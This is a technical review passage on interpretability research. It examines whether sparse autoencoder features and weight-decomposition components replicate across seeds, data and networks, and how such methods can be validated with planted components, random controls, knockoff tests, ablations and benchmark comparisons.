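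Parameter decomposition can produce this result when it splits an identity matrix, like the one in the SPD experiment. The four matrices AᵢAᵢᵀ sum to the identity, and so do the four matrices BᵢBᵢᵀ. In that case, the subspace is the finding to report.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. With 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their features under the strict test. With about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites the 30% without these conditions, but the figure varies a lot. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per position, and rose with longer training. Across nine of their Pythia runs, about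 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

Features that appear in only one run can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it identified the relevant text. Yet the feature's similarity to its assigned match in another run was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some meaningful features, and a convincing description is not evidence that a feature will reappear.

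Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than 30% or 42% partly because they compared only decoder directions, though the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% were in between, though they describe relatively few features as being there.

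Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. They were active at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To measure how much each kind matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the lower activity, but removing the unstable features still affected the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token much less.

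The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually. The main directions of the subspace they span in one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. However, the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the activation space's dimension, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. Agreement on the first few directions is therefore stronger evidence of reproducibility than agreement on the whole subspace.

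Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this, because every direction in a plane is within 45° of one of any four evenly spaced directions in it. The learned features must also have missed part of the plane or pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that ambiguity within a subspace may not explain every unstable feature in real models.

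Stability also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The TopK SAEs in the table keep a fixed number of features at each position, and the JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features per position | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
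| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable features, but it needs almost three times as many active features as TopK to explain about the same variance. In crosscoders, it also made shared features look specific to one model. A bias like that can appear in every run, so a stable dictionary may still be wrong.

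### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, so Li tested whether ablating a feature and ablating its match change a network's output in the same way. The networks were the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes in output is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

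Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. These shares may not hold for sparser dictionaries, because the SAEs were not very sparse. In one setting, 552 of 6,144 features were active on a typical image patch.

Li also gives a formula for how much the two features' contributions differ at the layer where the ablation takes place:

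error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' scores, and r is the size of the second set of scores relative to the first. If c is 0.7 and the scores are identical, the error is 0.6, and no value of r brings it below 0.51. Two features that only just reach the usual threshold therefore can't make nearly the same contribution as each other. Li's best rule based on directions alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. That rule predicted the wrong outcome for at most 3.4% of pairs, while the formula with a cut-off of 0.25 did so for at most 1.3%. Li added the formula after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors than the rule on a second sample of features from the same SAEs.

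A threshold of 0.7 is reasonable for testing whether a similar direction reappears. Someone who wants to use a feature from one run in place of a feature from another should compare the two features' effects.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the scores in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. Before each dictionary update, it searches for the sparse scores that best reconstruct each input. It then recalculates the nonzero scores without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. Another penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

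Across four vision and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six other methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of them on each measure.

Duplicate features can distort such comparisons. On the image model CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar directions raised the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was included.

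Choi and colleagues tested methods on artificial data whose true features they knew. Methods that agreed more across seeds recovered those features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for scores. This supports using agreement as a guide when the true features are unknown, although the artificial data satisfied the method's assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. ConSDL takes more computation than an SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

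Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, penalizing the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the proportion of live features that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the features died. In one setting, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Most of the rise in the proportion therefore came from removing features that did not replicate. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but did not test one.

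They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, they counted only features for which a language model could write a valid description. This excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled with the penalty and none of the 300 sampled without it.

Another option is to use the variation between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The analyst has to train several SAEs, but gets an estimate of how stable each feature is.

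### Weight components with different seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different seeds on the same small language model, and did the same with transcoders.

| What they matched | MMCS between runs | MMCS at initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole weight components | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoder trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
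| Cross-layer transcoder trained on activations | 0.61 | – |
| Transcoder trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |

The figure for whole components looks low because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. A value of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.53 for each direction, consistent with the first two rows.

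VPD's components replicate across training runs far more than expected by chance, but much less than those of a transcoder trained on activations. The training objective seems to explain most of the gap, because the components of transcoders trained on the final output replicate slightly less than VPD's. Reproducing a layer's activations constrains a decomposition more than reproducing the final output, but some of those constraints concern activity the network never uses.

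An average also doesn't show how agreement varies between components. An MMCS of 0.48 could mean that 40% of the directions match perfectly and the rest are at the chance level of 0.13, or that every direction has a cosine near 0.48. An analyst could trust some of the components in the first case and none in the second. Reappearance probabilities would distinguish the two cases.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. Networks may learn well because so many different settings of their weights work, and there may likewise be many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. They would like decompositions from different seeds to agree, but think it matters more that a decomposition is faithful to the network's computation.

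Low agreement could also arise because training runs stop at different imperfect solutions, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between SAEs. Comparing the runs' losses, including the loss under harmful ablations, would help to tell these explanations apart. If one run has clearly lower losses, the others are probably worse decompositions. If the losses are about equal, the analyst can check whether the runs' unmatched components span the same subspace.

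### New data

Most seed studies keep the data fixed. Two of them, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, even used the same order of training examples in every run. Two people who choose their own training texts may therefore see less agreement than these studies report.

An analyst can isolate the effect of the data by splitting the documents into two halves and training two SAEs on the first half and one on the second, all with different seeds. If 60% of features match between the two SAEs trained on the same half, and 50% match between SAEs trained on different halves, the change in data accounts for about 10 percentage points of the mismatch. Using one seed for both halves would be misleading, since shared starting weights can produce matches by themselves. A feature may also fail to reappear because the second half contains few relevant examples, as could easily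 happen with a feature for Khmer text.

The directions and the scores should both agree between the halves. The scores can be compared directly only on a third set of documents that neither SAE was trained on.

Features still depend on the seed even with more data. In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable features fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. For methods without random choices, such as CCA, the main way to test stability is to use new data.

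### Retrained networks

Retrained networks with the same outputs can differ in which inputs they treat as similar. For example, if a linear network must return a two-number input unchanged, W₂W₁ must be the identity matrix. Each matrix below is written row by row.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 0.1) |
| W₂ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −10), (0, 10) |
| Hidden activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) |
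| Cosine between those activations | 0 | 0.995 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 203 |

The two inputs have unrelated activations in A, so a decomposition of A would probably find one direction for each input. In B their activations are almost the same, so a decomposition might find a large direction that both inputs share and a small one for the difference. Both decompositions could be accurate, so their components' failure to replicate would not be evidence against either.

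Braun and colleagues identify networks that cannot differ in this way. They measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their hidden activations. For linear networks that solve a task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, as A does, the task and its data fix all these inner products. The hidden activations of two such networks can differ only by the rotations and reflections mentioned earlier, so a component can have identical scores in both networks even when its directions in the two are perpendicular.

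Good performance does not rule out networks like B. Braun and colleagues prove that neither low error on new inputs nor robustness to input noise ties the hidden activations to the task. In the example, input noise passes through the same product W₂W₁ in both networks, so it has the same effect on the output. Robustness to noise in the weights does favour A, for the same reason it favoured the weights (2, 3) over (6, 1). Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared weights, should also favour networks like A. Scores are therefore more likely to replicate between networks trained with weight decay.

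Conversely, the scores can match perfectly when the networks compute different functions. This happens if someone keeps A's first matrix and changes its second, so effects on the output need a separate comparison.

To match components between retrained networks, the analyst runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates the scores. With 16,384 features in each, there are 268 million possible pairs, and rare features easily produce false matches. Two features that are each active only once, at the same position, have a correlation of 1. Excluding very rare features helps, as does choosing the pairs on some documents and measuring their correlation on others.

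Such matching has produced little direct evidence so far. Li cites an earlier study that matched single neurons of two networks by correlation. Some neurons had a clear partner, while others matched only as groups that spanned a common subspace, much like the stable and unstable features of SAEs. The susceptibility component for induction heads also reappeared in three retrained models.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) varied both the network seed and the SAE seed in *PHYSSAE*. They trained networks to solve six physics problems, with three copies of each network and three SAEs for each copy. SAEs fitted to the same copy had an average matched cosine of 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the 0.27 expected from random directions in dictionaries of this size.

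They tested whether each copy had some feature whose scores followed a known physical quantity, without matching features between copies. For the heat equation, the best correlation averaged 0.85 over the three copies, with a spread of 0.04. So the finding that a network has a feature for a quantity can replicate, even when the feature itself doesn't replicate across SAE seeds. They checked these correlations by shuffling single points in space, which has the same weakness as shuffling single text positions.

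Patil and colleagues also claim that the region where an ablation changes the output is equally concentrated in every copy. They report a spread below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. These spreads may include differences between physical quantities as well as between copies, so the table does not support the claim.

### Different architectures

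Networks of different widths have no common activation space, and a feature in layer 6 of one network may appear in layer 10 of another. The analyst can compare scores on the same inputs, after aligning the tokens if the models divide text differently, and should search all layers for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study that found corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. In the SharedSAE study, separately trained SAEs from the four models had a correlation of about 0.44, which also suggests partial agreement.

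Chaudhari and colleagues used a single crosscoder to find features shared by a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, so those features are not evidence of replication. Testing replication would mean fitting a separate SAE to each model, matching the features by their scores, and comparing how ablating the matched features changes each model's predictions.

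## Testing components when the true ones are unknown

Researchers could check the results of APD and SPD on toy networks because they knew the right components. For a language model, the right components are unknown, so analysts usually check how well the proposed components reconstruct the data, whether they have readable descriptions, and whether they reappear in another run. Incorrect components can still pass all three checks.

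### How good signs can mislead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known, equally common features and trained SAEs with 3,200 dictionary directions on them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its directions. The activations had 100 dimensions, and a sum of 20 directions chosen from 3,200 can come fairly close to most points in such a space even if the directions are wrong.

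The same paper trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping some of the SAEs' weights random or close to random. Some features still had clear descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A description only identifies which inputs activate a feature. Inputs with related meanings tend to have similar activations, so even a random direction can be active on many of them.

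An SAE feature can replicate across seeds without matching the network's own feature. Suppose a network has one feature for "dog" and another for "golden retriever", which is active only when "dog" is. A picture of a golden retriever needs both features, but an SAE can represent it with one by merging the two directions into a single retriever feature and using "dog" only for other breeds. This gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer active features, so training favours it whatever the seed. The SAE's "dog" feature will therefore replicate, even though it is inactive on golden retrievers. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, cites a study that found this problem, called *feature absorption*, in SAEs for real language models, where changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

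### Planted components

An easy first test is to run the method on artificial data made from known, or *planted*, components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard data set for this, *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active in each sample. The features' base probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. At most one of a parent's children can be active at a time.

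The benchmark has two recovery scores. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), despite its name, is the average absolute cosine between SAE directions and true directions after one-to-one matching. The other score treats each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature and computes the F1 score. The two can differ a lot. For example, an SAE feature that has exactly the right direction but is active on only half of the samples where it should be, and on no others, has a cosine of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

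Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs of SAE, each with 4,096 features. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which choose active features one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the reconstruction of these SAEs improved and their recovery got worse, because they were using the overlaps to fit the data. *Matryoshka* SAEs, whose first few features must be able to reconstruct the data without the rest, reconstructed it poorly but recovered the true features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in a simple form and the SAEs did not extract all of it.

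These SAEs had a quarter as many features as the data, so some mixing was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE to have fewer features than a real model. Korznikov and colleagues removed this cause of mixing by giving their SAEs the right number of features and the right number of active ones.

| How common the true features are | SAE design | Variance explained | True features recovered |
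|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 |
| All equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| From very common to very rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |
| From very common to very rare | TopK | about 71% | 43% |

The feature frequencies help explain the third row. The most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all activity and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE that ignores the rare features loses almost no explained variance. Someone looking for a rare behaviour therefore can't tell from the reconstruction error that the SAE has missed it. The result for equally common features is more worrying because rarity cannot explain it.

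The two studies disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of the four designs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of five. The studies used different training settings and slightly different scores. An analyst should repeat the test with the settings intended for the real analysis rather than rely on a published ranking.

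The test data satisfy the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a real network. Passing shows that the method can find such components where they exist, but a real network may not be organised that way.

### Random controls

Next, using the real network, the analyst trains a second decomposition as a control, in which something important is random, and computes the same scores for both decompositions. If the scores are similar, they cannot be evidence for whatever the control lacks.

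Korznikov and colleagues trained three such controls on the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The first keeps the SAE's dictionary directions fixed at random values and learns only which inputs activate each feature. The second keeps the encoder weights random and learns the directions and activation thresholds. The third learns the directions too, but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

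They compared the SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model writes a description of a feature, and a second uses it to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse probing* finds the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. The editing test measures whether copying feature scores from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there.

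The best control scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. For probing the figures were 0.69 and 0.72, and for editing 0.73 and 0.72. However, no single control matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
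| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. So the controls come close to the trained SAEs but do not match them.

Only the control with nearly random directions matched the trained SAE on editing, but its features could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Both are still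 fairly close to the trained SAE's scores, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form.

The editing test is also less informative in the other two layers, because all the scores there are close to 0.5. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since the score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. On Llama 3 8B, one control explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

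Another kind of control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar. The activations of a random network still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can find features for particular words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend running random controls routinely and measuring how abstract the features are.

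A decomposition that scores no better than a control may still be right, because the test may be too easy. A large advantage is evidence that training found something the control lacks. However, an SAE can beat a control with random directions by describing the text well, without having found anything the network learned. Only a control that uses a randomised network would reveal this.

### False discoveries among many components

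Analysts often search a large dictionary for features related to one thing, such as sentiment. Suppose 10,000 of the features are unrelated to sentiment and 200 are related, and the analyst tests each at the 1% level. About 100 of the unrelated features will pass by chance. If the test also detects 150 of the related ones, about 40% of the roughly 250 features that pass will be false positives.

*Knockoffs* are a way to limit the share of false entries. The analyst creates an artificial copy of every feature's scores. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and each copy has the same correlations as its original with all the other features. But the analyst makes them without looking at the labels, so they can't contain any extra information about sentiment. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. For feature j, the test statistic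 is

Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

If a feature adds no information about sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many features exceed t by chance. The method selects all features with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries, for example 10%.

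Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He took the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, because the method needs more samples than features. With q set to 10%, the method selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

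Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features examined are noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not show this. A real feature for place names may fail because it has nothing to do with sentiment. A feature that duplicates another may also fail, because it adds nothing once the classifier has the other one. He also interprets features with strongly negative values of W as misleading, although chance alone can produce such values and the method uses them to estimate the number of errors.

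The 10% limit is approximate. It applies on average over repeated analyses, not to any particular list. It also requires copies that are statistically indistinguishable from the originals, but Enkhbayar drew his from a normal distribution, which can produce negative values and almost never produces exact zeros. SAE scores are never negative and are often exactly zero. He also used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the list would change with new copies.

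Features that pass carry information about the label that the other tested features do not. The network may not use that information, so the analyst also needs interventions.

### Interventions on new inputs

If an analyst ablates 1,000 components and keeps the one with the largest effect, the measured effect will probably overstate the true one, because the search also favors components that scored high by chance. The analyst should therefore choose components on some inputs and measure their effects on others. The analyst should also run the same test on random components of similar size, since the editing test shows that nearly random features can also change a model's output.

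Bal's audit, published in July 2026, shows what interventions can add to a geometric comparison. He trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network stored 22 of them and dropped the ten least important. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations. He matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the largest absolute cosine, and counted a cosine of at least 0.90 as recovery.

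For each match, he generated 500 inputs that contained only the true feature and checked whether the SAE feature was active. He also ablated the SAE feature and divided the drop in the correct output by the average change in the other outputs. Finally, he forced the SAE feature on when the true feature was absent.

| | SAE with 4 active features | SAE with 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| First run: best matches that were never active | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
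| Rerun: true features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Rerun: recovered features whose match was never active | 2 | 3 |
| Rerun: median ratio of intended to other effects | 134 | 68 |

The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features had no causal effect. That figure comes from the first run (17 of 22), and only one of those 17 matches had a cosine above 0.90. The rerun gives a fairer estimate, in which 3 of 18 recovered features had no causal effect for the worse SAE and 2 of 22 for the better one. Bal describes the rerun as confirming the first result, but the worse SAE recovered only about 11% of the features in the first run and 82% in the rerun, so the exact rates mean little.

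The two failures in the better SAE occurred despite cosines above 0.999. Like the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the small network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, including features 1 and 8. Because Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, it assigned the same SAE feature to both. That SAE feature was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, so ablating it had no effect on feature 8. But setting its score to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 and hardly changed the others.

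Bal concludes that the SAE learned only one direction for the pair. But the SAE had 128 directions available, so it may have learned a separate one for feature 8 with a slightly lower cosine, which the matching would have missed. Matching on signed cosines would show which is true. In either case, checking whether a matched component is active when it should be takes almost no computation, and it can reveal an error even when the cosine is 0.9998.

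Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts that he defined with eight positive and eight negative example prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was never active. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The poor matches could be a fault in the SAE, but the concepts may also have been poorly measured, because so few prompts give only a rough estimate of a concept's direction.

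A component that passes both interventions has a specific effect on the output for the inputs tested. If ablation fails but forcing works, as with feature 8, the component is useless for detecting the feature but may still be useful for steering. If both fail, the match is probably wrong, although in a large network another component may have taken over.

### Whether benchmarks track true quality

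Few analysts run all these tests themselves, and many rely on benchmark suites such as SAEBench, which combines probing, editing, interpretability and ablation scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares some of these scores with ground truth, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench.

Two of the scores depend on ablation. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the features most important for one concept and checks whether this harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. SCR then removes the features associated with the bias and measures how much the classifier improves. The table gives rank correlations with the MCC, for concepts that the SAEs were large enough to learn.

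| Benchmark | Features used or removed | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single-feature concepts | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, single-feature concepts | 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 (the usual setting) | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 (the usual setting) | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well but can become too easy. With 16 features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is unrelated to recovery at its usual setting. It looks better with 500 features, but its correlation with recovery was even higher, at 0.71, when the concepts were rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although it looks acceptable at its usual setting.

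Tests on real activations showed similar problems. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 features fell as training continued, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The paper recommends against using either metric. It could not test the interpretability and editing scores against planted features, because interpretability scores need real text and editing scores need a real language model.

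It did measure how much these scores vary between repeated evaluations of the same SAE. Two SAEs evaluated once each need to differ by about 0.016 in interpretability, or 0.035 in single-feature probing, for the difference to be clearly more than noise. The paper considers this precise enough for almost any plausible comparison. But scores also vary between SAEs of the same design trained from different seeds. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

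### A planted test for joint methods

Most of these tests were designed for SAEs, which use activations alone. Korznikov and colleagues note that their random controls could also be applied to transcoders and crosscoders, but they have not tried this. A joint method can also find a real component but wrongly label it as shared, an error that an SAE cannot make.

Two published tests check crosscoders for this error. Jiralerspong and Bricken planted some concepts in two artificial models and others in only one of them. They counted a concept as recovered if a crosscoder feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also reported how often a feature that the crosscoder classified as exclusive to one model matched a shared concept, or the reverse.

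*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) plants 64 features in both model A and model B, another 32 only in A, and another 32 only in B. It tests a crosscoder whose components are *blocks*, each with several scores instead of one. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B in the same block. A's decoder can use one score in the block while B's decoder uses another, so both reconstructions are good. The block has large decoder weights in both models, so an analyst would probably call it shared. An ordinary crosscoder is less able to combine unrelated features this way, because both decoders multiply the same score.

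Neither test includes weights or outputs. The toy networks used for APD and SPD have known weights, but no components planted in only one view. The design proposed below combines the two approaches, and nobody appears to have published results for it.

The network has 60 inputs, most of them zero on any one sample, and each input is the score of one planted component. It computes

h = W₁x
y = W₂h + Sx

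where h has 64 neurons and S is a direct path from the input to the output. Component i has a direction uᵢ in the hidden layer, a direction wᵢ in the output, or both. The hidden directions are perpendicular, so W₂ can read some of them and ignore the rest.

| Planted components | Hidden activations | Output | Effect of ablating the component's part of W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20, shared | uᵢ | wᵢ, through W₂ | Removes xᵢwᵢ from the output |
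| 21–40, individual to the activations | uᵢ | None | None |
| 41–60, individual to the outputs | None | wᵢ, through S | No such part exists |

The analyst gives the method the activations, the outputs and, if the method uses them, the weights. The analyst can then score how well it recovers the components, whether it correctly classifies each one as shared or individual, and whether it predicts the effects of ablation. All three scores should come from new samples. If the method reports 20 shared components but five are individual to the activations, a quarter of the 20 are misclassified, even if all their directions are right.

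To test what the weights contribute, the data can be changed so that component 21 always has the same score as component 1. The activations then contain u₁ and u₂₁ only as a sum, and no comparison of activations and outputs can separate them. A method without access to the weights should return a direction halfway between the two, whose cosine with u₁ is 0.71, below a threshold of 0.8. W₂ uses u₁ but not u₂₁, so a method that uses the weights well could find u₁. The data should also include some shared components that are much weaker in one view than in the other, because L1 crosscoders tend to misclassify those.

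As a control, shuffle the pairing between views, as in the permutation test for CCA. Each view keeps its components, but none are shared any more. If a method finds 18 shared components in the original data and 6 in the shuffled data, up to a third of the 18 may be false. The same control works on a real network.

Shuffling does not suit methods such as VPD, which run the network to produce its own outputs. A network with randomised weights, as used in the experiments by Heap and colleagues, is a better control for these methods.

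The first version of this test is easy because 64 neurons have room for 40 perpendicular directions. With 20 neurons, the directions would overlap, and W₂ could no longer map components 21 to 40 exactly to zero. Ablating one of them would change the output slightly, so the analyst would have to measure each component's true effect instead of assuming it is zero.
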